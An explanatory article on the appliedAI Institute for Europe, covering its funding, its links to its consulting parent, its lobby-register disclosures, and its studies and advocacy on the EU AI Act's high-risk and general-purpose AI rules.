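# The appliedAI Institute for Europe in German and EU AI policy

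## What is the appliedAI Institute for Europe, and who pays for it?

The appliedAI Institute for Europe (the Institute) is a nonprofit company with offices in Munich and Heilbronn. It runs courses and events on artificial intelligence, publishes free tools and research, and helps companies and public bodies follow the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. It also tries to influence how Germany and the EU regulate AI. The Institute gets most of its money from donations. Its only shareholder is the appliedAI Initiative (the Initiative), a Munich consulting firm.

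The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *About us* states the organisation's goal of becoming Europe's leading partner for skills in "trustworthy AI", an EU policy term for AI that is lawful, ethical and technically sound. Neither that description nor the company's formal object mentions lobbying. REVISA Andresen's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2025*, the audit of the Institute's latest accounts, reproduces the object in full. The object covers research and education, and mentions the AI Act only as rules that the Institute helps others to comply with.

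The Institute describes its political work in the Lobbyregister, where organisations that lobby the German parliament (the Bundestag) and the federal government disclose their people and money. It reports that it sits on political advisory bodies, writes position papers and talks regularly with politicians who specialise in the field. The July 2026 version of its entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), adds the regulation of AI to the topics it campaigns on. The previous year's entry mentioned only development and use.

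### The Institute and its commercial parent

The Initiative is the older of the two organisations. Andreas Liebl founded it in 2017 inside UnternehmerTUM, the start-up centre linked to the Technical University of Munich, according to appliedAI's company history. An older biography, Knowledge4Innovation's *Andreas Liebl*, lists Google and NVIDIA among the partners he set it up with and gives the number of partners at the time as 50.

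In 2022 the appliedAI Initiative became a separate company with two equal owners. According to REVISA Andresen's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses und des Lageberichts*, the audit of the Initiative's 2025 accounts, UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH contributed the existing appliedAI business, appraised at €25 million, and IPAI Management GmbH paid in €25 million in cash. IPAI stands for Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence, an AI campus in Heilbronn, about 200 kilometres north-west of Munich. The Institute also dates from 2022. Its articles are from 13 June, and a week later the Munich tax office confirmed that they met the conditions for nonprofit status.

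The Initiative sells advice. In 2025 it had an average of 83 employees, compared with the Institute's 35, and revenue of €10.1 million. It lost €2.9 million that year and €8.8 million the year before. According to TECH's *Andreas Liebl*, a speaker biography for a 2026 conference, the Initiative works with more than half of the companies in the DAX, the index of Germany's 40 largest listed firms.

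Some of this business depends on the AI Act. In the management report that accompanies the accounts, the Initiative's directors put the growth of AI consulting in Germany at about 19 percent in 2025 and attribute it partly to the law's phased introduction. They also expect more demand from companies that need to make their AI systems transparent, explainable and compliant. So the parent earns money by helping firms cope with a law on which its subsidiary lobbies. It is hard to tell whether the parent would benefit more from lighter or heavier regulation, because its clients would presumably like fewer duties, but complicated duties bring in consulting work.

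The Initiative has paying clients and owners who put capital into it. The Institute has tax privileges, and in return German law requires it to spend its funds promptly on its nonprofit purposes. It therefore matters which of the two made a statement, because a position paper from one does not necessarily express the view of the other.

In practice, though, the Institute and its parent, the Initiative, are closely linked. Liebl is a managing director of both. Reports of misconduct at the Institute go to Rade Milinkovic, the Initiative's finance director, at the Initiative's address. Under a contract of August 2022, the Initiative provides the Institute with personnel, finance, events and marketing services, and what the accounts call strategy services. It is unclear how much the Institute pays for these. The Institute's accounts put the Initiative's charges for 2025 at €279,000 including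 tax, while the Initiative's accounts put them at €433,000 before tax. REVISA Andresen audited both sets of accounts, and neither report explains the difference.

### Who speaks for the Institute

KI-Campus' *Dr. Andreas Liebl* lists a doctorate in entrepreneurship from the Technical University of Munich, work at the consultancy McKinsey and a post as managing director of UnternehmerTUM. Liebl is also a member of the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum of governments and experts, and advises it on innovation and commercialisation.

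Frauke Goll joined as second managing director in July 2023 (appliedAI Institute for Europe, *Neue Doppelspitze*, 2023). She left the post on 1 April 2026, and Liebl has since run the Institute alone. The legal notice and press page on the Institute's website still name both.

Till Klein and Lajla Fetic also appear repeatedly in the policy work. Both were on the Institute's list of lobbyists in October 2025, alongside Liebl and Goll. By July 2026 the list had grown to six, with Goll gone and Wolfgang Fischer, Demian Niemeyer and Jaimee Victoria Lau added. The register does not give job titles, but authorship gives some indication of who writes the papers. Klein is the first author of the Institute's most recent major position paper, *Input on the AI Omnibus* (Klein, Niemeyer and Deo, 2026), which also carries the names of Fischer and Goll.

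appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Legal notice* lists seven advisory board members: Helmut Schönenberger, Reinhold Geilsdörfer, Philipp Gerbert, Rolf Schumann, Volkmar Denner, Kirsten Rulf and Gerhard Oswald. It does not give their employers, former offices or terms of appointment, and neither the lobby register nor the annual accounts provides these details. The Institute's disclosures therefore do not establish what ties the board members have to industry or government, including those of Rulf, whose background would be relevant to judging the Institute's access to policymakers.

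### What the lobby register shows

The Initiative entered the register on 16 November 2022 and the Institute on 5 June 2025. Before registering, the Institute published a position paper on the AI Act in 2023, which its *Press- & Brand Hub* lists among that year's press releases, and sent two statements to members of the Bundestag in March 2025. This does not show a breach, because German law requires registration only when lobbying meets certain criteria, for example when it is regular or permanent, and neither entry indicates a violation.

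The Institute declared no lobbying costs for 2024, its first reporting year, according to the October 2025 version of its Lobbyregister entry (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). The July 2026 version contains the figures for 2025, which are quite different.

| What the Institute declared | For 2024 | For 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main donor | KI Stiftung Heilbronn | IPAI Foundation |
| Donation | €5,490,001 to €5,500,000 | €6,590,001 to €6,600,000 |
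| Public grants above €10,000 | none | €1,090,001 to €1,100,000, Bavarian digital ministry |
| Spending on lobbying | €0 | €100,001 to €110,000 |
| Full-time posts for lobbying | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The Institute's audited accounts for 2025 record €5.5 million in donations and €1.1 million from public funding programmes, €6.6 million in total. The register lists €6.6 million in donations from the IPAI Foundation, but this figure seems to include a €1.1 million grant from Bavaria, so adding the two would count the grant twice. If it does, private donations stayed level at about €5.5 million from 2024 to 2025, and the increase in funding came from the state. The Bavarian grant is for the Bayerischer KI-Innovationsbeschleuniger, a project to speed up the use of AI.

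The Institute earns very little itself. Its revenue in 2025 was €191,000, including €78,000 from a commercial activity it started that year. It spent about €5.7 million, nearly two thirds of it on staff, and carried €1.5 million in unspent donations into 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. It depends heavily on one donor rather than on selling services to the companies whose interests it discusses.

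The donor's identity is only partly clear. KI Stiftung Heilbronn and the IPAI Foundation are both nonprofit companies. The Institute names KI Stiftung Heilbronn as its supporter on its press page and in its *Compass Document*, a brochure about its plans. The register and the accounts do not show whether the IPAI Foundation is the same body under a new name or a separate one, nor do they identify the people or companies that fund them. The IPAI Foundation's name suggests a link to IPAI Management GmbH, which owns half of the Institute's parent. If the link exists, the same circle in Heilbronn co-owns the consulting firm and funds the nonprofit, but the filings do not confirm it.

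Lobbying made up a little under 2 percent of the Institute's total spending in 2025. Six people shared the equivalent of one full-time post, so most of them lobby as a minor part of their job. The reason for the rise from zero in 2024 is less clear. The Institute may have begun to lobby in earnest in 2025, when Germany was preparing its own law to carry out the AI Act, or it may have started to count the hours only once it had registered. Even so, it was speaking publicly about policy in 2024, when it put out a press release on how AI regulation "made in Germany" could succeed.

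The German register also covers only lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, while much of the Institute's effort has gone to Brussels. The German figures are therefore a poor measure of its policy work as a whole. The Institute is also listed in the EU Transparency Register, the equivalent for the European institutions, under number 921015448668-91, which Klein and colleagues print in their paper.

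The Initiative has declared much less. Its entry from November 2023, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), lists lobbying costs of between €1 and €10,000 for 2022. The negotiations on the AI Act were then close to their end, and the Initiative was the only one of the two companies in the register. Its later entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), gives the same range for 2025, with 0.05 of a full-time post, or roughly one working day a month. Liebl is the only lobbyist listed, and the company states that it is not currently seeking to change any particular law. By then the Institute was doing nearly all of the two companies' declared lobbying.

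Bavaria also funds the Institute's parent, the Initiative, though the amount is uncertain. The company declared about €3.6 million from the Bavarian digital ministry for 2025, for KI Transfer Plus, which helps medium-sized firms adopt AI. Its accounts for the same year show only €920,000 in grants. The register lists the larger sum as a partial reimbursement of costs, so the company may have booked some of it elsewhere or declared money for more than one year.

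### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The law sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. A high-risk AI system, for example software that ranks job applicants or a safety component in a medical device, may go on the market only if it meets strict requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. The law also requires transparency about chatbots and deepfakes, so that people know they are dealing with AI. Most other systems face few new obligations.

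The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopted their own version of the law. From June to December 2023, they negotiated a common text with the Commission in closed three-way talks called a trilogue. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024.

One of the hardest disputes concerned models with no single purpose, such as those behind ChatGPT, which appeared more than a year after the Commission's proposal. Parliament called them foundation models, defined as models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The final law uses the term general-purpose AI (GPAI) models for those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. All providers of GPAI models must document them, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models,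 which the law treats as carrying systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk.

The rules apply in stages. The timeline in *AI related EU Policy Initiatives* (2026) dates the bans to 2 February 2025, the GPAI rules to 2 August 2025, and the high-risk rules to August 2026 and August 2027. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

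## What evidence did appliedAI bring to the negotiations on high-risk AI?

The cost of the AI Act depends largely on how many systems count as high-risk. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. The Initiative challenged that estimate twice before the trilogue began, with a survey of startups and investors in December 2022 and a study of 106 business AI systems in March 2023. The Council had just settled its position when the survey came out, and Parliament was still working on its own.

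Andreas Liebl and Till Klein wrote both the survey and the study. The Initiative published the survey with the help of six national AI associations, and the study jointly with the Bavarian digital ministry. The Institute's role was to host the database of classified systems.

### The survey of startups and investors

appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) collected responses from 113 startups and other AI developers in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden between mid-October and mid-November 2022. Fifteen venture capital firms answered a separate questionnaire a few weeks later. According to appliedAI's slides on the results, national associations helped distribute the survey, which used open online forms. Respondents therefore selected themselves, and companies worried about the law had more reason to take part.

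Each startup chose which of the draft law's risk classes applied to its own flagship product. A third chose high-risk. Another 15 percent were unsure, Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023) reported. The survey's summary gives a range of "33% - 50%" because the upper figure includes the unsure startups and is rounded up from 48 percent. The questionnaire pointed respondents to the lists of high-risk uses, and 65 percent had looked into the law beforehand. But nobody checked their answers, and Liebl and Klein acknowledge they do not know how well the respondents understood the rules.

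About half of the startups expected the law to slow their development work. According to the survey's summary, 16 percent were considering ending AI development or moving outside the EU. The results section, however, puts that share at about 12 percent and gives 16 percent as the share that expected to benefit from the law.

The answers on cost are also hard to interpret, because startups saw the EU's estimate in the questionnaire before giving their own. The EU expected compliance to cost a company with 50 employees and one high-risk product €193,000 to €330,050 if it had no quality management system, and €159,000 to €202,000 if it did. Half of the 63 who answered stayed within the EU's range, but people often stay close to a number they have just read.

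One founder's company was developing software that warns intensive care staff when pressure in a patient's brain is about to rise. The founder said certification under the EU's existing law on medical devices would cost €300,000 to €400,000, after a wait of around 12 months, but could not estimate what the AI Act would add. The company had already dropped a tool for predicting hospitals' demand for blood because the hospitals' data protection officers had no means of releasing the data. The costs and delays the founder could name came from older laws, but the added uncertainty of the AI Act was enough to make the company consider leaving medicine for music software.

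In the most quoted result, 73 percent of the investors (11 of 15 firms) expected the law to make European AI startups less competitive. The chart gives the number of answers as 14, but no whole number out of 14 comes to 73 percent. The answer options were balanced, running from a significant increase to a significant decline, but the introduction to the questionnaire was less neutral. Investors read there that about 38 percent of startups expected to be high-risk and that another 17 percent might be, both higher than the final results. Only 60 percent of the firms had looked into the law before, and only superficially.

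Other findings about investors are based on even fewer answers. The French trade site ActuIA reported that 15.8 percent of investors planned to put more money into European AI startups, which is three answers out of 19.

Liebl and Klein used these results to ask lawmakers to narrow the high-risk criteria until the share came closer to the Commission's forecast of 5 to 15 percent. This treats the forecast as a target. If more systems are high-risk than the Commission expected, the law will cost more than the Commission planned for. That is a good reason to revisit the costs, but it does not show that any particular system is on the list by mistake.

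### The classification study

The second publication, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), looked at actual systems. Liebl and Klein took 106 descriptions from a public library that appliedAI had built in a project funded by the federal economics ministry. The systems do ordinary company work in ten business functions. They assess job applicants, for example, or look for suppliers or forecast what customers will buy. For each one, the study asked four questions:

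1. Is it an AI system as the draft law defines the term?
2. If so, does the law apply to it?
3. If so, does the law prohibit it?
4. If not, is it high-risk?

The fourth question depended on two lists in the draft. Annex II listed EU product safety laws, and an AI system could be high-risk if it was a product covered by one of them or a safety component of such a product. Annex III listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement. Any AI system that the draft neither prohibited nor classed as high-risk counted as low-risk.

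The study classed 19 of 106 systems as high-risk and 44 as low-risk, and left 42 as unclear. The remaining system, an airport security tool with facial recognition, might have been prohibited. The high-risk share was 18 percent, slightly above the top of the Commission's range. If every unclear system also counts as high-risk, the total rises to 61 systems, or 58 percent.

Liebl and Klein justify the higher figure, 58 percent, by arguing that companies in doubt will assume the stricter class. They also write that, in discussions with the European institutions, most of the unclear cases could fall into the lower class. If "most" means more than half, at least 22 of the 42 would not be high-risk, and the high-risk share would be at most 39 out of 106, or 37 percent. The 58 percent is best understood as a guess about how cautious companies would be, because by the study's own account it is too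 high as an estimate of what the law required.

The 18 percent is also not very reliable, because it depends on which systems the library happened to include. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, but none of the 14 marketing and sales systems were. The library held between 8 and 14 systems for each business function, regardless of how common they are in practice. Ten more human resources tools of the same kind would have raised the share from 18 to 24 percent. Liebl and Klein state that their results do not represent AI as a whole, since they left out systems made for particular industries, such as medicine.

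Some of the 42 cases were unclear only because the library described them too briefly. The negotiators could resolve only the cases that were unclear because the law was vague.

Several of appliedAI's partner companies, which the study does not name, also helped turn the draft rules into the four questions. Companies that use AI benefit from an argument that the rules are too broad or too vague. The study prints its reasoning for many individual systems, so readers can check those cases, but it does not test whether two people would classify the same system in the same way. Liebl and Klein put that question to the European institutions instead.

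### Two unclear cases

The draft text that the study used counted an AI system as high-risk if it allocated tasks to workers on the basis of their behaviour or personal characteristics. Swisscom, a Swiss telecoms company, uses AI to send each incoming call to the employee who handles that type of call best. If a company in the EU used the same software, the law would apply to it and would not ban it, but might class it as high-risk. The software seems to choose employees by their past performance, which is a kind of behaviour. But it is unclear whether an incoming call is a "task", or whether the software merely recommends the best next step.

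Liebl and Klein suggested looking at the consequences for the worker. The system would be high-risk if the employer authorised it, told employees to follow it and would penalise those who did not. A suggestion that employees were free to ignore would not count as a task. This test is workable, and the call-routing software could well be high-risk under it.

The same question produced a much weaker example, a chatbot from the food brand Maggi that recommends recipes and explains how to peel a pineapple. The study counts it as unclear because it gives people instructions based on their preferences. But the rule appears under the heading of employment, and cooking at home is not employment. Liebl and Klein later conclude that private use of a cooking chatbot is probably not high-risk, but the chatbot is still among the study's 42 unclear cases.

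**Predictive maintenance.** In another case, cameras beside a railway line photograph passing freight trains. Software looks for damaged parts, sorts the damage into seven types and reports it to the maintenance team. Railways were on the draft's list of product safety laws, so the software might be high-risk if it was a "safety component". The Commission's draft defined this as a component that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. (The study claims at one point that the draft had no definition, then quotes it on the next page.)

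Whether the software counts as a component of the train depends on where the product ends. On a narrow reading it does not, because the cameras are not part of any train. On a wider reading it does, because a train may have an accident if the software misses serious damage. The draft was also unclear about whether the software would remain high-risk if inspectors still examined every wagon, in which case a software failure may endanger nobody. Liebl and Klein asked for a clear boundary and a definition focused on systems that are the main or only safeguard.

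The answer would have made little practical difference for this system because, according to the study, the draft listed rail law in a section to which the high-risk requirements did not directly apply. The system still counts towards the 58 percent.

Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) had the same difficulty, however, when they classified several hundred German AI products independently of appliedAI in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*. They could not settle 21 cases, eight of them because of the term "safety component". Three of those eight were predictive maintenance products. They added that companies may give up their backup checks as they come to trust the software, which could turn a product into a safety component without any change to its code.

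### What the final law did with these requests

The study asked for clearer definitions, more examples and better guidance. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 met some of these requests.

| Request in the 2023 study | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Use a European definition of critical infrastructure | Yes, by reference to an EU directive of 2022 |
| Give examples of safety components in critical infrastructure | Yes, water pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in data centres |
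| Limit "safety component" to the main or only safeguard | No, the definition is almost the same as in the 2021 draft |
| Define "task" | No |
| Clarify exceptions for work against money laundering | Partly, for the administrative work of certain public authorities |
| Define "criminal offence", "evidence" and "fact" | No |
| Provide guidance with examples | Yes, the Commission must publish guidelines |

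None of this shows that the study influenced the law. The European definition, the two examples and the exception for public authorities were already in the Council's draft of 25 November 2022, which Liebl and Klein quote. Liebl and Klein supported changes that the governments had already agreed on. They also asked for new definitions, which the legislators did not adopt.

The same caution applies to the survey's demand for narrower criteria. Article 6(3) of the final law exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk. But Hauer and colleagues note that the Council's November draft already exempted systems whose output is only accessory to a decision. Liebl and Klein thank Commission and Parliament staff for constructive exchanges, and ActuIA reported that members of the European Parliament received the survey data. However, no available source traces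 a change in the text to either publication.

The two terms remain difficult. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, gives the example of shift-planning software, which may be low-risk if it plans around expected customer numbers but can easily become high-risk if it takes employees' characteristics into account. Predictive maintenance may be low-risk for factory machines but high-risk for wind turbines. The Commission published its draft guidelines on such questions only on 19 May 2026.

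### How the numbers compare with later and independent counts

Four studies have estimated what share of AI systems in Germany or Europe is high-risk. The table includes unclear cases in every total, so some percentages differ slightly from the published ones.

| Study | What it counted | High-risk | If all unclear cases are high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI, survey, 2022 | 113 startups, by their own view of their main product | 33% | 48% |
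| appliedAI, classification study, 2023 | 106 AI systems for general business functions | 18% | 58% |
| Hauer and colleagues, 2023 | 535 AI products and projects in Germany | 30% | 34% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | 628 German startups, by their riskiest use of AI | 22.6% | 33.6% |

Hauer and colleagues used a public database in which companies and researchers describe their own AI projects. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar classified each entry separately under the Commission's 2021 draft, then discussed their differences. They settled on a classification for 514 cases, 311 of which all three had classified the same way before the discussion. They classed 160 of the 514 as high-risk, or 31 percent, and another 39 as subject only to transparency rules. Together the two groups make up 39 percent, although the abstract gives the regulated share as "about 30%".

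The independent study had far fewer unclear cases than appliedAI's, 4 percent compared with 40. Much of the gap is probably because the independent study removed entries that were too vague to classify, while Liebl and Klein kept such systems and counted them as unclear. If appliedAI's 42 unclear cases are also left out, its high-risk share becomes 19 out of 64, or 30 percent, almost the same as in the independent study.

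That match is partly a coincidence, because the two studies covered very different systems. Of the 160 high-risk products in the independent study, 98 were medical devices, which appliedAI had excluded. This also explains why Hauer and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar number. Most of the high-risk products in their data already came under strict rules, so they saw no sign of overregulation there. They warn that their database is not representative either.

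The Institute's 2026 study is the largest of the four and the only one based on the final law. Five language models classified 2,451 uses of AI by 628 startups, and human reviewers then checked the results. The reviewers moved 55 startups out of the high-risk class and none into it. Of the 559 startups that the team could classify, 142 (25.4 percent) were high-risk. With the 69 unclear startups included, the share lies between 22.6 and 33.6 percent.

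The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 percent does not apply to German AI startups, but the Commission estimated a share of AI applications, while the Institute counted companies. The study classes a startup with four products as high-risk even if only one of them is. If each of the 142 startups had just one high-risk use, those uses would make up about 6 percent of the 2,451, which is within the Commission's range. The true share is probably higher, since some startups will have several, but the study reports only the riskiest use for each company. It also does not account for the Article 6(3) filter, which would move some systems into a lower class.

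The company-level figure is still a useful indication of how many startups will have to deal with the high-risk rules, because one high-risk product is enough to bring a startup under them. It is a much weaker indication of how much of Germany's AI the law regulates strictly.

The Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) makes these differences easier to examine. It combines the 106 systems from the 2023 study with the 535 from the independent one, which the Institute added in September 2024. On its website, the Institute describes the database as a reference for companies and authorities and a source for researchers. It also warns that the classifications date from 2023 and do not account for the Article 6(3) filter, so companies should not rely on them to determine their current duties.

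### How others received the studies

Judith Gerlach, then Bavaria's digital minister, gave the strongest endorsement in her foreword to the March 2023 study. She called some of the results alarming, argued that the unclear classification would cause companies unnecessary expense, and wrote that there was still time to change course. Gerlach was not an outside reviewer, because her ministry, the Bavarian State Ministry of Digital Affairs, was a publisher of the study. The ministry's press release on the study also mentioned KI Transfer Plus, its joint programme with appliedAI.

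Startup and AI associations, several of which had helped produce the survey, spread its findings. The German AI association KI Bundesverband, one of the contributors, republished the summary. The Digital Poland Foundation, another partner, issued a press release titled *Artificial Intelligence Act will reduce the competitiveness of the European AI ecosystem* (2022), which presented the expectation of 11 investors as a plain prediction. Allied for Startups' *Exploring the impact of the AI Act on Startups in Europe survey* repeated the main figures, including the doubtful 16 percent for startups that might stop or leave, and all six policy demands. In Britain, Whittaker's *EU AI Act* summarised the survey for the law firm Burges Salmon.

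Science|Business pointed out that the sample was modest and found an investor with a different view. Herman Kienhuis of the venture capital fund Curiosity said the fund was not avoiding high-risk AI, and that compliance with EU rules could become a selling point. He expected the law to be good for European startups overall.

That disagreement was about the law, not the survey's methods. No published criticism appears to address either the survey or the 2023 study by name. Hauer and colleagues come closest in substance, but they do not mention appliedAI.

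## What did appliedAI say about general-purpose AI and the final deal?

In its 2022 survey of startups and investors, appliedAI also asked startups whether their own system was "general purpose", and 45 percent of the 112 that answered said yes. Liebl and Klein concluded that lawmakers had the large models of big technology companies in mind, but that the rules would also apply to many European startups. They asked lawmakers to take this into account.

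The questionnaire's definition was much wider than the one in current law. It covered any system that performs "generally applicable functions", such as image recognition, translation or pattern detection, and that others may use in different contexts. A startup selling image recognition software could reasonably say yes without having trained a large model. So the 45 percent is not an estimate of how many startups the final GPAI rules affect. The startups also answered before ChatGPT came out in late November 2022.

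According to the survey, a startup that said yes would have the duties of a general-purpose AI provider. That overstated the Council's position at the time, which Bitkom (2023), Germany's main digital industry association, later summarised. The duties applied only to general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, and the Commission first had to define them in a further legal act. A provider could also avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions.

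Klein, speaking for the Initiative, called it reasonable to regulate general-purpose AI because most large models came from outside the EU. He objected that nobody had assessed the consequences, since the Commission's 2021 impact assessment did not consider such rules. This was a fair point. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the Commission's proposal had no provisions on general-purpose AI, and successive Council presidencies added them later.

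### Liebl and the open letter of June 2023

In June 2023 Parliament went further than the Council. Article 28b of its version placed duties on the provider of every foundation model, whatever the model was for. By Bitkom's account, providers would have had to:

- assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy
- check their training data for possible bias and test the model throughout its life
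- limit and record its energy use
- give documentation to companies that build on the model
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of models that generate content would also have had to prevent illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

More than 150 executives protested in an open letter, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), which Fortune (2023) covered on 30 June. The signatories included the chief executive of Siemens, the founders of the French model developer Mistral, and "Andreas Liebl, Applied AI, CEO". The list does not show whether Liebl signed for the Initiative or the Institute, so his signature is evidence of his own view at the time but does not establish the Institute's position.

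The signatories argued that Parliament's rules would impose disproportionate costs and liability risks on developers and drive companies and capital out of Europe. They wanted the law to set out only general principles, which an EU-level expert body would apply and keep adapting in dialogue with business. Krempl and Hahn reported in *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*, an article for the German technology site heise, that the signatories considered self-regulation sufficient. In the letter itself, however, the signatories called for a regulator and listed transparency, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release as matters to examine.

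Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that studies foundation models, reports that one signatory, the law professor Philipp Hacker, had proposed requirements for such models. People could evidently sign the letter and still favour some binding rules, so it is unclear which, if any, Liebl would have accepted.

Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's negotiators, blamed the letter on "the aggressive lobby of a few". He told critics that the draft required transparency and "nothing else", but Article 28b required more.

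### The dispute of autumn 2023

Spain held the Council presidency during the trilogue and sought a compromise. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI* (2023) describes the three tiers Spain proposed in October. All foundation models would face transparency rules. "Very capable" models, identified by the amount of computation used to train them, would face additional requirements. The third tier would cover general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users.

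Parliament was ready to accept tiers. But at a Council working group on 9 November, Germany, France and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Taylor Wessing attributes the reversal to pressure from national AI companies, especially Mistral and its German competitor Aleph Alpha. The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation" in an informal paper. Developers would follow codes of conduct and initially face no sanctions for breaking them, according to a Euractiv report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

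On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise. Every provider would have to document its model, and providers of models with systemic risk would have additional duties. Systemic risk would initially be measured by computing power.

Bitkom had already rejected Parliament's approach in October, arguing that risks arise when someone uses a model for a particular purpose. Its example was a model that could be used both to detect skin cancer and to sort job applications. Skin colour matters greatly for detecting cancer but must not affect hiring, so a developer who does not know the purpose cannot properly assess the risk. In a press release of 23 November, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), Bitkom's president backed the three governments and called the tiers a wrong turn because a model's size does not measure its risk.

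On the same day, Bitkom and 32 other industry associations signed DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). They asked for rules on foundation models to cover only transparency, and warned that compliance for a single AI product could cost a small company well over €300,000. That figure comes from the EU's estimate for high-risk products, not foundation models.

Bitkom's example works well for harms that depend on how a product is used, but less well for a flaw in the model itself, which can spread to every product built on it. Jascha Bareis made this argument in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). He added that codes without outside checks or sanctions would be little more than a list of principles, and that the costs would fall on the small companies and public bodies that use the models. The signatories of a statement published by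 CAIML, an AI centre at Vienna's technical university, warned that self-regulation had already failed with social media.

European business was also divided. Stanford CRFM reported that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, wanted requirements for foundation models. Smaller companies mostly build on models that others have developed, so they have an interest in making developers share information.

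The KI Bundesverband represents companies on both sides. In June, KI Bundesverband (2023) rejected Parliament's extra duties and proposed a general labelling requirement for AI-generated content instead. By 30 November, in a statement under its English name, the association agreed with the three governments that the law should focus on applications, and it opposed tiers based on computing power (German AI Association, 2023). But it also wanted model developers to meet a defined list of minimum requirements, including documentation for downstream companies. Without this, it argued, a company might be liable for a high-risk product whose underlying model it could not properly check.

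The European AI Forum, an umbrella group, proposed different rules for open and closed models in a joint statement with Aleph Alpha and two other AI companies. Developers who published their model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Closed models would need external safety tests before release and independent audits afterwards. The statement does not name appliedAI, and it is unclear whether either appliedAI company belonged to the Forum.

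Neither the Institute nor the Initiative is known to have commented publicly on foundation models between July and early December 2023, so their views on the Spanish tiers and on mandatory self-regulation are unknown.

### The deal and the Institute's response

The negotiators reached agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December. They kept a tiered system for general-purpose AI models, according to Clifford Chance's *The EU's AI Act* (2023). The German AI Association (2023) judged that the deal largely followed Spain's recent proposals and was in some respects lighter than Parliament's position. France and Germany had wanted a single category of foundation model under self-regulation, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*. The final law instead has tiers and binding duties, and providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to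 show that they meet those duties.

Within days of the deal, the Institute published a position paper, *The race to compliance started the last weekend*. The Institute wrote that the following months would decide whether the law encouraged innovation or held it back through bureaucracy. In a press release of 14 December 2023, it called the deal an important milestone and urged companies and authorities across Europe to work together on applying it. The Institute noted in the release that the rules for foundation models and general-purpose AI would take effect after 12 months, but did not assess them there.

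The Institute also said that its experts, together with the Initiative, had contributed to the law "from the start" through events with policymakers in Brussels, empirical studies and expert advice in committees. The Institute did not yet exist when the Commission proposed the law. The release does not include the names of the committees or the content of the advice, so the two companies may have given unpublished advice on foundation models.

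### Why appliedAI wanted Germany to approve the law

The deal still needed the member states' approval. Their representatives were due to vote on 2 February 2024, and Germany was considering abstaining. On 27 January the Institute and the Initiative issued a joint statement calling on the German government to vote yes. They feared that other countries would follow if Germany abstained.

They argued mainly that having no AI Act would be worse than having this one. If the Act failed, they expected member states to pass their own laws, leaving companies with different rules in each country. That would make it harder to sell across Europe, raise compliance costs and discourage investment. Liebl added that the coming European elections and forming a new Commission would delay any new attempt by months. In the meantime, companies would hold back from using AI because they did not know which rules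 would apply.

Little more than a year earlier, Liebl and Klein had warned that the draft law would limit Europe's ability to innovate. appliedAI now called the framework "acceptable", though in need of improvement. The two positions are compatible, because in 2022 lawmakers could still rewrite the text, whereas by January 2024 the German government could only accept or reject it. The argument about national laws was plausible, but appliedAI gave no evidence of how many countries would have passed their own laws or how much the differences would have cost.

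The statement came with a list of demands:

- Faster technical standards, because companies were already developing products that would come under the law.
- Power for the AI Office, the Commission's new unit for AI, to initiate changes to the rules or make adjustments itself.
- Continuous monitoring of startups, with quick funding programmes if the law harmed them.
- A body that would give companies binding interpretations in under three months, and the same time limit for replies from authorities in general.
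- Support to reduce companies' costs and to train both developers and supervisors.
- An innovation council to balance the AI Office.

The three-month limit would have helped companies with systems like those whose classification the 2023 study left unclear, since they would want an answer before spending money on compliance. But a "binding" answer is difficult to give under EU law, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what a regulation means. A public body could at most promise to stand by its own answer, and a court might later disagree.

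The proposed innovation council would have brought together industry, AI initiatives, startup centres and startups. appliedAI is an AI initiative, and UnternehmerTUM, which co-owns the Initiative, is a startup centre, so the council would have represented organisations like them. The proposal did not list consumer groups, trade unions or researchers. The AI Act as adopted has an advisory forum that includes civil society and academia as well as industry and startups.

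The KI Bundesverband made a very similar case a day earlier. Both organisations warned of greater "collateral damage" if the law failed, and both attributed months of uncertainty to the elections and the new Commission. Some of their phrases are almost identical. The two had worked together on the 2022 survey and may have coordinated, although neither mentions doing so.

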